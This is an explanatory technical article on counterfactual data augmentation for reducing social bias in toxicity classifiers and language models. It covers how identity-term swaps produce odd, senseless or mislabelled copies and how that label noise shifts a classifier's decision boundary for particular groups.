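# Unrealistic counterfactuals as label noise in bias mitigation for text models

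## Counterfactual data augmentation and the labels it copies

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a technique for reducing social bias in text models. It adds copies of training sentences to the training set, each naming a different social group from its original, to weaken any link in the data between a group and a label or trait. These copies are called counterfactuals, and the words that name or mark the group ("Muslim", "gay", "she", "elderly") are called identity terms. Programs usually produce the copies in bulk, without human review. Some copies are ungrammatical, absurd or false, and some no longer fit the label copied from the original. Training labels that differ from the label a careful reader would give are called label noise.

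### Why harmless sentences scored as toxic

The technique addresses a problem that is easiest to see in toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

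"Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of training comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic. If that share also holds for the training comments, roughly 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%, of those containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation gives about 19% for "muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual". A classifier that raises its score whenever "gay" occurs will therefore be right more often than not on the training data, which has too few harmless examples of the word to correct it.

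Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured how much a classifier's toxicity score changes when only the identity word in a sentence changes. Their baseline classifier, which had no correction for bias, scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. It scored "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46, the Jewish version at 0.28 and the Christian version at 0.04.

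Those networks were small by today's standards, but the pattern persisted in later models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) examined machine-generated text that Perspective API, a public toxicity scorer, had flagged. "Gay" occurred in 4.1% of the flagged passages and in 0.7% of all passages. As a rough check, one of the paper's authors read 50 random passages and judged 32% to be false alarms and another 34% to be unclear.

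Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to bring the worst-affected identity terms back to the normal ratio of toxic to harmless text. This remedy works well when enough harmless writing about the group is available. CDA needs no new writing because it makes the missing examples from sentences already in the training set.

### Swapping the word and keeping the label

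Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced the method under its present name. For a classifier it runs as follows:

1. A program searches each training sentence for words on a list of identity terms. Lu and colleagues used pairs such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen.
2. It replaces each such word with its partner. "She is a nurse", to take an example from Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, becomes "He is a nurse".
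3. It gives the new sentence the label of the old one. This is the copied label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set in the ordinary way.

In symbols, if $D$ is the set of sentences $x$ with labels $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new training set is

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

The same $y$ stands beside $x$ and beside $c(x)$.

In a made-up dataset, 500 comments contain "gay", 290 of them toxic, and 100 others contain "straight", 10 of them toxic. After a swap in both directions, with the originals kept, each word occurs in 600 comments, 300 of them toxic. Which of the two words a comment contains no longer helps to predict its label. But the toxic share for both words is now 50%, far above the normal rate. CDA makes the two shares equal but, unlike Dixon and colleagues' added passages, does not bring either back to the average.

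The method worked on Lu and colleagues' main task, coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In one system, their measure of how unevenly the model linked occupations to "he" and "she" fell from 3.00 to 1.03. Accuracy barely changed, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 67.2 before and 67.4 after.

Longer lists of identity terms produce more copies of each post. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) compiled 85 Dutch identity terms and found 2,649 posts containing at least one. From these posts they generated between 15,175 and 49,104 counterfactuals, depending on the method. The largest set has more than eighteen counterfactuals for every human-labelled post.

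### Keeping the original or throwing it away

The version above is two-sided, meaning that both the original and the copy stay in the training set. In one-sided augmentation, the copy replaces the original. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a software package that collects bias mitigation methods, offers both and uses the two-sided version by default.

A full one-sided swap reverses the bias in the made-up comments above. "Straight" now occurs in 500 comments, 290 of them toxic, while "gay" occurs in 100, 10 of them toxic. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, found a similar effect in language models. They took public models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on counterfactuals alone. This shifted the link between gender and profession more than two-sided training did,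 but it sometimes went too far and tied professions to the opposite gender from the one in the original data.

Two-sided augmentation has the drawback of doubling the text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that almost every word in a doubled corpus occurs an even number of times, and that the vocabulary is too small for the corpus's length. Nobody knows exactly how these oddities affect a model. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, swaps each document with a probability of one half and keeps only the resulting version. In the made-up case, each word would then occur in about 300 comments, about 150 of them toxic, and the corpus would stay the same size. The swap applies to the whole document, so a person who is "she" in one sentence does not become "he" in the next.

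### Language models, where the text is the label

A language model has no separate column of labels. In training it assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the training loss for a sentence of $n$ words is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

For a language model, the correct answer at each position is the word that appears there. Lu and colleagues remark that its counterfactuals therefore need no labels, which is true in that there is no separate label to copy. But the text still supplies targets, and when a program changes a word early in a sentence, the words after it remain the targets even though the context for predicting them has changed.

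In a language model, label noise means wrong next words, or wrong hidden words in models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Elizabeth and then uses "she" and "queen". A careless swap changes those words but leaves the name, which trains the model to predict "he" and "king" after "Elizabeth". "He is a nurse" doesn't add this kind of noise, since it is an ordinary sentence and true of many people. An example from Webster and colleagues falls in between. They turn "the man who pioneered the church" into "the woman who pioneered the church", which is good English but may be false of the church in question. Whether that counts as noise depends on whether the model is supposed to learn facts about churches or only how people write about men and women.

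Counterfactual augmentation can still reduce bias substantially. Webster and colleagues tested whether BERT rated a sentence about a nurse as closer in meaning to one about a woman than to one about a man, and did the same for other professions. In the ordinary model, these preferences correlated at 0.56 with the share of women in each profession. After two-sided augmentation, the correlation was 0.06, though it varied considerably between runs. Accuracy on the underlying task did not change.

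### The assumption of an unchanged label

Everything above depends on one assumption: the correct label does not change when the group does. If $y^*(x)$ is the label a careful reader would give to $x$, the method needs

$$y^*(c(x)) = y^*(x)$$

for every sentence it copies. Lu and colleagues state a condition for this, namely that the program generates the counterfactuals properly, and they ask that the sentences stay sound in grammar and meaning. For many sentences the assumption is plainly right. "Some people are straight" is as harmless as "Some people are gay".

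The copied label is not right for every counterfactual. Garg and colleagues use the name asymmetric counterfactuals for pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where the group matters to the meaning and only one sentence is a familiar insult. Asking for the correct label of a sentence that no competent writer would produce doesn't help much either. The open question about the method is what a model learns when the copied label is wrong or the swapped sentence makes no sense. Bauer and colleagues suspect that noise from unrealistic counterfactuals caused some of their own puzzling results, but they did not test the idea.

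One can at least put a symbol on the problem. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) asks what the true label $y'$ of a generated counterfactual is, and writes $\delta$ for the probability that it differs from the original label $y$:

$$P(y \neq y') = \delta, \quad 0 < \delta < 1.$$

Plain CDA treats $\delta$ as zero. Because the copies far outnumber the originals, even a small $\delta$ produces many wrong labels. At a hypothetical error rate of 5%, Bauer and colleagues' largest set would contain about 2,450 wrong copied labels, nearly as many as there were original posts.

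### Counterfactuals that should change the label

The counterfactuals used to reduce bias are label-preserving, meaning that the group in the text changes but the label stays the same. A separate line of work uses almost the same vocabulary for label-flipping counterfactuals, in which a writer or a program edits a text just enough that its label should change, for instance by turning a sexist tweet into a harmless one, and gives it the new label. *iFlip* (2026), which describes a method for refining such edits through repeated feedback, also calls training on them counterfactual data augmentation.

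The difference matters most when the edit falls on an identity term. If an editor makes a sexist tweet harmless by changing its gendered words, the pair of tweets is evidence that those words made the original sexist, and a classifier trains on that evidence. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found a problem of this kind in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They trained BERT to detect sexism and tested it on posts containing gendered words. Adding label-flipping counterfactuals to the training data increased the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged from 16% to 37%, although its overall F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

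An asymmetric counterfactual is in effect a label-flipping one that still carries the old label.

### Logit pairing

Garg and colleagues also tried a method that copies no labels. A classifier of their type first computes a raw score, the logit $g(x)$, which can be any number, and then squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1 by $f(x) = \sigma(g(x))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the logit of a sentence and that of its counterfactual:

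$$\sum_{x \in X} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\, |g(x) - g(x')|.$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary loss, $\Phi(x)$ is the set of counterfactuals of $x$, the expectation is a plain average over that set, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice they drew one random counterfactual per sentence at each step. If a sentence scores 0.98 and its counterfactual scores 0.02, their logits are about 3.89 and −3.89, so with $\lambda = 1$ the pair adds 7.78 to the loss.

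The penalty is zero only when the two logits are equal, so logit pairing makes the same assumption as CDA, but without an explicit label. It will push the logits for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" closer together unless someone removes the pair from $\Phi$.

### Measuring the difference between groups

The counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap measures how much a classifier's output moves when one identity term replaces another. For a single sentence it is

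$$\mathrm{CTF\ gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\, |f(x) - f(x')|,$$

and for a dataset it is the average over all sentences that have counterfactuals. With "straight" as the only replacement, "Some people are gay" has a gap of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96; with the Jewish, Muslim and Christian versions added, the average falls to 0.78. The problem is not confined to English or to 2018. Before any augmentation, Bauer and colleagues' Dutch classifier had a gap of 0.36 on short harmless phrases.

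Error rates compare groups in a different way, by checking the classifier's decisions against human labels. The true positive rate is the share of toxic texts that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. For identity terms $a$ and $b$, the differences are

$$|\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_b| \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathrm{FPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_b|.$$

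If a classifier flags 90 of 100 toxic comments that mention Muslims and 80 of 100 that mention Christians, the true positive rates differ by 0.10. If it also flags 30 of 100 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 5 of 100 that mention Christians, the false positive rates differ by 0.25.

Authors combine these differences in various ways, so their figures are not always comparable. Garg and colleagues average over all pairs of terms. Dixon and colleagues compare each term with the overall rate and add up the results, so a longer list of terms tends to give a bigger number. Both measures depend on the threshold above which a score counts as toxic. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn that changing this threshold can drastically change the results, and that all such comparisons presuppose a test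 set with reliable labels.

The CTF gap can be computed on any text without labels, but it relies on the same assumption as the training methods. The gap would be zero for a classifier that gave every sentence a score of 0.5, and also for one that had learned from bad copied labels to treat "That's so gay" as no worse than "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues dealt with this by reporting the gap separately for toxic and harmless comments and giving more weight to the harmless ones, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs. Finding the insults that such a classifier misses still requires measuring the true positive rate on real comments labelled by people.

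## How swapping words produces senseless sentences and wrong labels

Most faulty counterfactuals arise because a swap program works one word at a time, while grammar, truth and labels depend on the whole sentence. Researchers have written rules to prevent many of these faults, but each rule misses some cases or leaves some bias in place.

### Words with two meanings and words without a partner

Tokpo and Calders ran an existing swap program on a collection of professional biographies, and it turned "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Pairing "bachelor" with "spinster" makes sense for unmarried people but not for university degrees. Garg and colleagues list identity terms with two meanings among the causes of illogical swaps. "Straight" can mean "heterosexual" or "direct", so a program could turn "Give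 me a straight answer" into "Give me a gay answer".

A word missing from the list stays the same while the words around it change. The same program rewrote a biography in which Laura found her passion for programming "after teaching herself some Python". Laura became Anthony and "her" became "his", but Anthony was still "teaching herself", because the list contained neither "himself" nor "herself".

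Some words have no counterpart to swap in. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give "breastfeed" and "uterus" as examples. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), which used word swaps as a baseline, leaves "transition" unchanged in text about transgender people because the word has no plausible substitute.

Pairing a word with a bad counterpart can do more harm than leaving it unpaired. The list that Lu and colleagues used pairs "manager" with "manageress", although "manager" has long applied to women too. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that swapping the two reinforces the idea that "manager" means a man. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 propose new word lists and a person check them. The checker removed this pair, calling one word ambiguous and the other archaic.

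### "Her", "his" and "him"

"Her" corresponds to "his" in "her teacher" and to "him" in "proud of her". A simple list of word pairs can match "her" with only one of these, so "her teacher was proud of her" might become "his teacher was proud of his". Lu and colleagues choose between "his" and "him" using part-of-speech tags, which mark the grammatical role of each word. These tags don't distinguish the two meanings of "bachelor", which is a noun whether it means an unmarried man or a degree.

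Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, manage without a tagger. They train chat models to answer equally well when two prompts differ only in race or gender. Some of their methods require rewriting an answer about a woman as an answer about a man, or the reverse. A function called $\tau$ does this with fixed rules:

- It swaps whole words from a list, such as "mother" and "father", "Mr." and "Ms.", or "black" and "white".
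- It makes all replacements in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". Swapping first one word and then the other would leave two groups of men.
- It changes "her" to "him" after verbs such as "gave" or before words such as "tomorrow", and to "his" everywhere else.
- It leaves quotations, code, web addresses and email addresses alone, along with fixed phrases in which the listed word doesn't describe a person, such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine".

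With these rules, "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" correctly becomes "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it". Applying the function twice restores the original text, so $\tau(\tau(y)) = y$.

Demir and colleagues describe the rules' limits. The rules do not change names, can get rare pronoun constructions wrong, and change every listed word, whoever it refers to. In one worked example, a man writes an email to Mr. Smith, and the swap turns the writer into a woman and the recipient into Ms. Smith. A language model could handle such cases better, but the function has to run on every answer during training. Calling a model each time would take a lot of compute and might introduce other demographic changes.

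### Names that no longer match their pronouns

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that a hand check of 500 swapped sentences found 22 incorrect ones, most of them with mismatched pronouns. In one, the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia "had another interesting outing as she only allowed 1 hit", because the program had changed the pronoun but not the man's name.

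Lu and colleagues avoid this by leaving a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun, so Queen Elizabeth remains a queen. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that the rule can strengthen the bias it is supposed to remove. If "He is a successful and powerful executive" follows a mention of Tom, the rule keeps "he" in the copy, and the enlarged corpus links "he" with "executive" twice.

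Their experiments partly support the objection. They trained word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and measured how much more closely male words were associated with mathematics and female words with art than the reverse. A score of zero means no difference.

| Treatment of the text | News articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Plain swap | 0.67 | 1.58 |
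| Swap that skips words tied to names | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| Swap that also changes names | −0.49 | 1.06 |

The skipping rule lost most of the improvement from plain swapping on the news articles but made little difference on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, changing the names as well reduced the association the most, and on the news articles it left none that the test could detect.

Swapping names requires a list of which name replaces which. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from United States Social Security records and matched them by both how common each name is and how strongly it belongs to one gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair Taylor with John, which would turn a man called Taylor into a man called John. If names were matched only on gender, James, a very common name, could be paired with Sybil, a rare one. Sybil would then appear mostly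 in sentences originally about men, and the model could learn to treat it as another male name.

Each name $a$ becomes a point $v_a$, whose coordinates record how often the name occurs with its more common gender and with its less common one. An algorithm called the Hungarian method then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of male with female names that makes the total distance smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{a} \lVert v_a - v_{\pi(a)} \rVert.$$

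Names such as Rose and Mark are also ordinary words, so a separate program first uses context to check whether each occurrence is a name. The method does not cover nicknames, and its list of names is based on births in one country. In the example above, the accountant's pronoun changed but her name, Memory, stayed the same.

Another approach replaces every name with a placeholder, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that the model will still encounter names, and the gender associations they carry, in real text once it is in use.

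### Agreement in languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, changing a noun's gender usually means changing other words too. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) uses the example "el ingeniero experto" ("the skilled engineer"). If a program changes only the noun, it produces the ungrammatical "el ingeniera experto". The correct form, "la ingeniera experta", also changes the article and the adjective. Hebrew marks gender on verbs as well.

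Their method has four steps:

1. A program analyses the sentence. It finds each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tags (such as masculine singular) and the words it depends on.
2. The program changes the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. A statistical model works out which other tags must change.
4. A second model, called an inflection model, produces the new word forms. Given "experto" and the tag "feminine plural", it should return "expertas".

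The third step assigns a probability to each possible sequence of tags $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ for the $n$ words of the sentence:

$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} k_i(t_i) \prod_{\text{links } i \to j} a_{ij}(t_i, t_j).$$

Each link joins two words by a grammatical relation, such as that between an adjective and its noun. The factor $a_{ij}$ is high when the tags of the two words agree in the way that their relation and parts of speech require. To discourage needless changes, the factor $k_i$ equals some number $\alpha > 1$ if word $i$ keeps its old tag, and 1 otherwise. When "ingeniero" becomes feminine, $a_{ij}$ favours a feminine tag for "experto", while $k_i$ favours its old tag. The model chooses the most probable sequence of tags.

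To test the model, native speakers prepared correct versions of 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. The model's tag changes were correct 93% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but it missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. Even so, the method reduced Zmigrod and colleagues' measure of gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages, without reducing grammaticality.

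The model handles phrases like "un ingeniero y escritor" ("an engineer and writer") especially poorly. Two nouns joined by "and" can differ in gender, and the model has no information showing that both nouns here describe the same man, so it may change one and leave the other. Adding that information would create loops in the network of links, and the model could no longer compute its answer exactly.

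*Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) notes that an inflection model does not see the rest of the sentence, which some French and Italian determiners depend on. The French for "my" is normally "ma" before a feminine noun, but "my female friend" is "mon amie" because the noun begins with a vowel. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains that for translation data, the program must also change the gender of the same people in both the sentence and its translation.

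Language models now do much of this rewriting. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make 669 gender-swapped copies of freelancers' profiles in five languages. In French, "un consultant expérimenté" correctly became "une consultante expérimentée". A human reviewer checked every copy and found that errors were fairly rare. They included altered technical terms and changes to the gender of people other than the freelancer.

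### Several mentions, only some of them changed

A sentence often refers to a group more than once. Garg and colleagues give the example "Christians go to church", whose natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". A program that swaps only the names of religions will produce "Jews go to church".

*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) criticises methods that replace only one word because the resulting sentences can be inconsistent. In "He and his friends are too jovial", replacing only "he" or only "his" leaves mismatched pronouns. In "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church", replacing only "church" would put the statue in another religion's building.

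The problem with Mr. Smith recurs when a program changes every listed word. In a news report that Görge and colleagues processed, a man named Jackson had a message for "his friend", whom he addressed as "brother". The program changed these to "her friend" and "sister" but left Jackson's name, so it changed the friend's gender as well as the speaker's pronoun. To make the right changes, a program has to identify which words refer to which person.

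### False history and unlikely bodies

A swap can produce a sentence that is grammatical but false. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how well models match pronouns to names, rejects swaps that contradict common knowledge, such as those that give a historical person the opposite gender.

Görge and colleagues try to avoid creating false history by skipping sentences where a swap is likely to produce it. Their program leaves a sentence unchanged if it includes a number from 1000 to 2029, which may be a year, or any of 34 political and historical terms, among them "president", "vote", "war" and "died". This rule would skip "Her dog died last week", where a swap does no harm. It also misses some real news. One sentence reported that a billionaire investor had enough backing for a ballot measure to split California into six states. "Ballot" is not one of the 34 terms, so the program changed the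 investor to a woman.

Swapping gendered words can produce sentences that conflict with facts about the body, because the word that causes the conflict is usually not on the swap list. For example, a program can replace "lady" with "man" and leave "pregnant" unchanged. After each swap, Görge and colleagues ask a language model whether the new sentence is acceptable, and their instructions give "The man is pregnant" as an example to reject. But some transgender men do become pregnant, so a filter that always rejects this sentence will also remove true statements about them.

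### Why age and religion are harder than gender

English writers reveal a person's gender whenever they use "he" or "she", even if gender is irrelevant to the subject. Görge and colleagues give the example "The engineer said she would review the code", which works just as well with "he". But writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the subject, so the rest of the sentence tends to fit only the original group.

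Their experiments on news, web and encyclopedia text produced many examples. A report about a Lutheran credit union became one about a "satsangi" credit union, or a Jewish one when a language model chose the replacement. A speaker who missed his fans, "especially the kids", now missed "the over-70s". In a complaint about Statcast, a baseball tracking system, "spoiling our children" became "spoiling our midlevels".

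Word swaps produce senseless sentences partly because some words, unlike "he", have no obvious partner. "Rabbi", for example, has no exact equivalent in Buddhism. The final lists are also uneven, with 53 words for Christianity and 18 for Buddhism, and the simpler version of the program picks a replacement at random from words of the same grammatical type. Using a language model to choose helps, but its instructions include "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as an example of a natural replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk, although Judaism has no established monastic tradition.

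A human judge accepted 40% of the simpler program's decisions for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. The judge looked at facts and context as well as grammar, which may help explain why the result for gender is so much worse than in the earlier hand check, which found 22 errors in 500.

Age is also tied to other facts about a person. Jouanneau and colleagues did not extend their method to age, and they note that age is closely related to years of professional experience. If a program changes the age of a consultant with thirty years of experience to 25, the profile contradicts itself. Making the profile consistent means changing the experience too, and then the two versions no longer differ only in age.

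*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) similarly argues that words for social groups aren't interchangeable in every context, so using every possible swap adds noise to the training data.

### When a fluent sentence needs a different label

Some swaps produce perfectly good English but make the copied label wrong. An asymmetric counterfactual is one whose correct label differs from that of its original because the group matters to the meaning. In the notation used earlier,

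$$y^*(c(x)) \neq y^*(x).$$

Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay". If raters marked it as toxic, CDA gives the harmless "That's so straight" the same label. A swap can also turn a harmless comment into a toxic one that is still labeled "harmless", as can happen when "Black power", a slogan of Black self-determination, becomes "white power", a slogan of white supremacists.

Garg and colleagues expect word swaps to produce wrong labels more often when the original comment is toxic. Suppose a comment is offensive only because it invokes a stereotype about one group, and a program can swap in any of nine others. All nine copies may lose the insult, which would make their toxic labels wrong. A harmless comment that mentions one of those other groups also yields nine copies, but only the one that names the stereotyped group would become offensive. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through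 Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) also connects asymmetric counterfactuals with stereotyped language.

This reasoning about toxicity may not apply to other tasks. In sentiment classification, Garg and colleagues expect asymmetric pairs to occur without such a clear split between labels. They add that the size and direction of the asymmetry depend on the task and on users' cultural sensitivities, which makes a universal list of exceptions hard to write.

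The group can also change the correct answer to an ordinary request. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and had a language model sort them by whether the answers should differ:

| Should the answer depend on the group? | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| Yes | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either way is reasonable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

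A pair counted as group-dependent if, for instance, one version was factually impossible, the answer had to name different people, or the group affected a health risk. About 15% of the pairs were group-dependent. That figure is not an estimate for ordinary training text, because 82 of the 379 pairs came from a source that supplied only group-dependent pairs. Without that source, the share is about 12%.

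The rules for grammar and names do not prevent asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so straight", which has no mismatched pronoun or missing ending. Protecting the phrase "black power" from swaps could prevent the "white power" error, but only if someone thought to include it. Demir and colleagues protect phrases in which the colour word does not describe people, so their criterion does not cover "black power".

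### Three kinds of faulty counterfactual

For a classifier, it helps to sort faulty counterfactuals by what has happened to the label:

- A **mislabelled** counterfactual is a sensible sentence with a wrong label.
- A **senseless** counterfactual has no clearly right label, because readers can't tell what it means.
- An **odd** counterfactual is ungrammatical, false or unlikely, but its label is still right.

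The table applies these definitions to a toxicity classifier.

| Counterfactual | Copied label | Label a careful reader would give | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's so straight" | Toxic | Harmless | Mislabelled |
| A comment supporting "white power" | Harmless | Toxic | Mislabelled |
| "Give me a gay answer" | Harmless | Unclear | Senseless |
| Anthony "teaching herself some Python" | Harmless | Harmless | Odd |
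| A "satsangi" credit union | Harmless | Harmless | Odd |

Only mislabelled counterfactuals are label noise in the strict sense, because a careful reader would reject their labels. An odd sentence still has the right label. A senseless sentence has no clear right label. If half the readers of "Give me a gay answer" take it as an insult and half as a typing error, "harmless" is no more wrong than "toxic". Senseless and odd sentences may still affect training by showing the classifier text that people rarely write.

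Whether a sentence is plausible is therefore separate from whether its label is right. Plausibility here means how likely a competent writer would be to produce the sentence, given grammar, context and fact. A supremacist slogan can be plausible but mislabelled, and Anthony's biography is implausible but correctly labelled.

The same swapped sentence can be merely odd in one task and have a doubtful label in another. The biography with "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy" still describes an accountant, so its label remains correct for a program that predicts occupations. But a toxicity rater might wonder whether "Mistresses" was meant as an insult. In coreference resolution, the label itself depends on names and pronouns, so *Counter-GAP* rejects swaps that change the correct match or leave it undetermined. In "Mary called John because he was late", "he" refers to John. If a program changes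 "John" to "Jane" and "he" to "she" but keeps "Mary", the result is "Mary called Jane because she was late", where "she" could refer to either woman.

The distinction between senseless sentences and wrong labels changes again for language models, because their training targets are the words themselves. From a sentence in which Anthony is "teaching herself", the model learns to predict "herself" where a careful writer would put "himself". A sentence that is only odd for a toxicity classifier therefore contains label noise in the strict sense for a language model.

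## How the noise moves the decision boundary for one group

A toxicity classifier learns from training labels, so its score estimates the probability that a text is labeled toxic. This is also the probability that the text is toxic if the labels are right, but the two probabilities differ for a group when many of the counterfactual copies that name it have wrong labels. The difference moves the decision boundary between the texts that the classifier flags and those it lets through.

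### From label errors to a shifted cut-off

Take all the texts that a classifier cannot tell apart, and let $p$ be the share of them that are truly toxic. Two error rates describe the labels:

- $r_0$ is the share of truly harmless texts labelled toxic.
- $r_1$ is the share of truly toxic texts labelled harmless.

A text can get a toxic label in two ways. Either it is toxic and its label is right, which has probability $p(1-r_1)$, or it is harmless and its label is wrong, which has probability $(1-p)r_0$. The sum is the probability $q$ that the classifier learns:

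$$q = p(1-r_1) + (1-p)r_0 = (1-r_0-r_1)\,p + r_0.$$

Suppose the classifier flags every text with a score above 0.5. Setting $q > 0.5$ and solving for $p$ gives the texts it flags:

$$p > \frac{0.5 - r_0}{1 - r_0 - r_1}.$$

The cut-off on the score is still 0.5, but it acts like a different cut-off on the true probability. Natarajan and colleagues proved this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) for label errors that depend only on whether a text is truly toxic. The result requires $r_0 + r_1 < 1$, because above 1 a toxic label would be evidence that the text was harmless.

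If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the cut-off does not move, because $(0.5 - r)/(1 - 2r) = 0.5$. With $r = 0.2$, a true probability of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.74, and 0.1 becomes 0.26. The scores move towards 0.5 but do not cross it. In *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, Novello and Tonello (2025) derived the same formula for $q$ for neural networks trained with a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They also proved that these losses need no correction when the error rates are equal, a result that contradicts many earlier papers on cross-entropy.

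One-sided errors do move the cut-off:

| Error rate | Only harmless texts mislabelled | Only toxic texts mislabelled | Both mislabelled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

If half of the harmless texts are mislabeled as toxic and every toxic text is labeled correctly, the cut-off reaches zero and the classifier flags almost every text.

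### Harmless copies labelled toxic

In a hypothetical dataset, 200 real comments mention group B, and 20 of them are toxic. A program copies 1,000 comments about group A, 400 of them labelled toxic, and replaces A's name with B's. Of the 400 toxic originals, 150 are toxic only because of what they say about A, perhaps a stereotype that nobody holds about B. The copies of these 150 comments are harmless but keep the toxic label.

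| Texts about B | Total | Labelled toxic | Truly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real comments | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Copies | 1,000 | 400 | 250 |
| Together | 1,200 | 420 (35%) | 270 (22.5%) |

There are 930 truly harmless texts about B, and 150 of them have a toxic label, so $r_0 = 150/930$, or about 16%. No toxic text has a harmless label, so $r_1 = 0$. The effective cut-off is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.161}{1 - 0.161} \approx 0.40.$$

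A comment about B with a true probability of 0.45 now scores 0.54, so the classifier flags it. A comment about A with the same true probability still scores 0.45 and passes, because A's labels are correct. A harmless comment about B with a true probability of 0.02 rises to 0.18 and also passes. If the formula holds, the extra false alarms will be borderline comments, such as heated arguments, rough jokes and quotations of other people's abuse.

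Comparing the labelled rates would not reveal this. If the program also copies B's 200 comments and swaps in A's name, and those labels are all correct, A too has 420 toxic labels among 1,200 texts. Both groups then have a labelled rate of 35%, the balance CDA aims for, but the correct rates are 35% for A and 22.5% for B.

### Attacks labelled harmless

A hateful counterfactual can also be mislabeled as harmless. "Christians own most of the banks here" is a harmless remark about a town, but replacing "Christians" with "Jews" repeats an old antisemitic accusation, and the copy keeps the original's label.

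Suppose all 400 toxic labels in the example are right for the copies, but 90 of the 600 harmless comments turn into attacks on B. Then 490 texts about B are truly toxic, and 90 of them are labelled harmless. This gives $r_1 = 90/490$, or about 18%, with $r_0 = 0$, and the cut-off rises to $0.5/(1-0.184)$, or about 0.61. An attack on B with a true probability of 0.55 scores 0.45, so the classifier misses it. A developer who looked only at false positive rates would not notice, because this classifier makes fewer false alarms about B than one trained on correct labels would.

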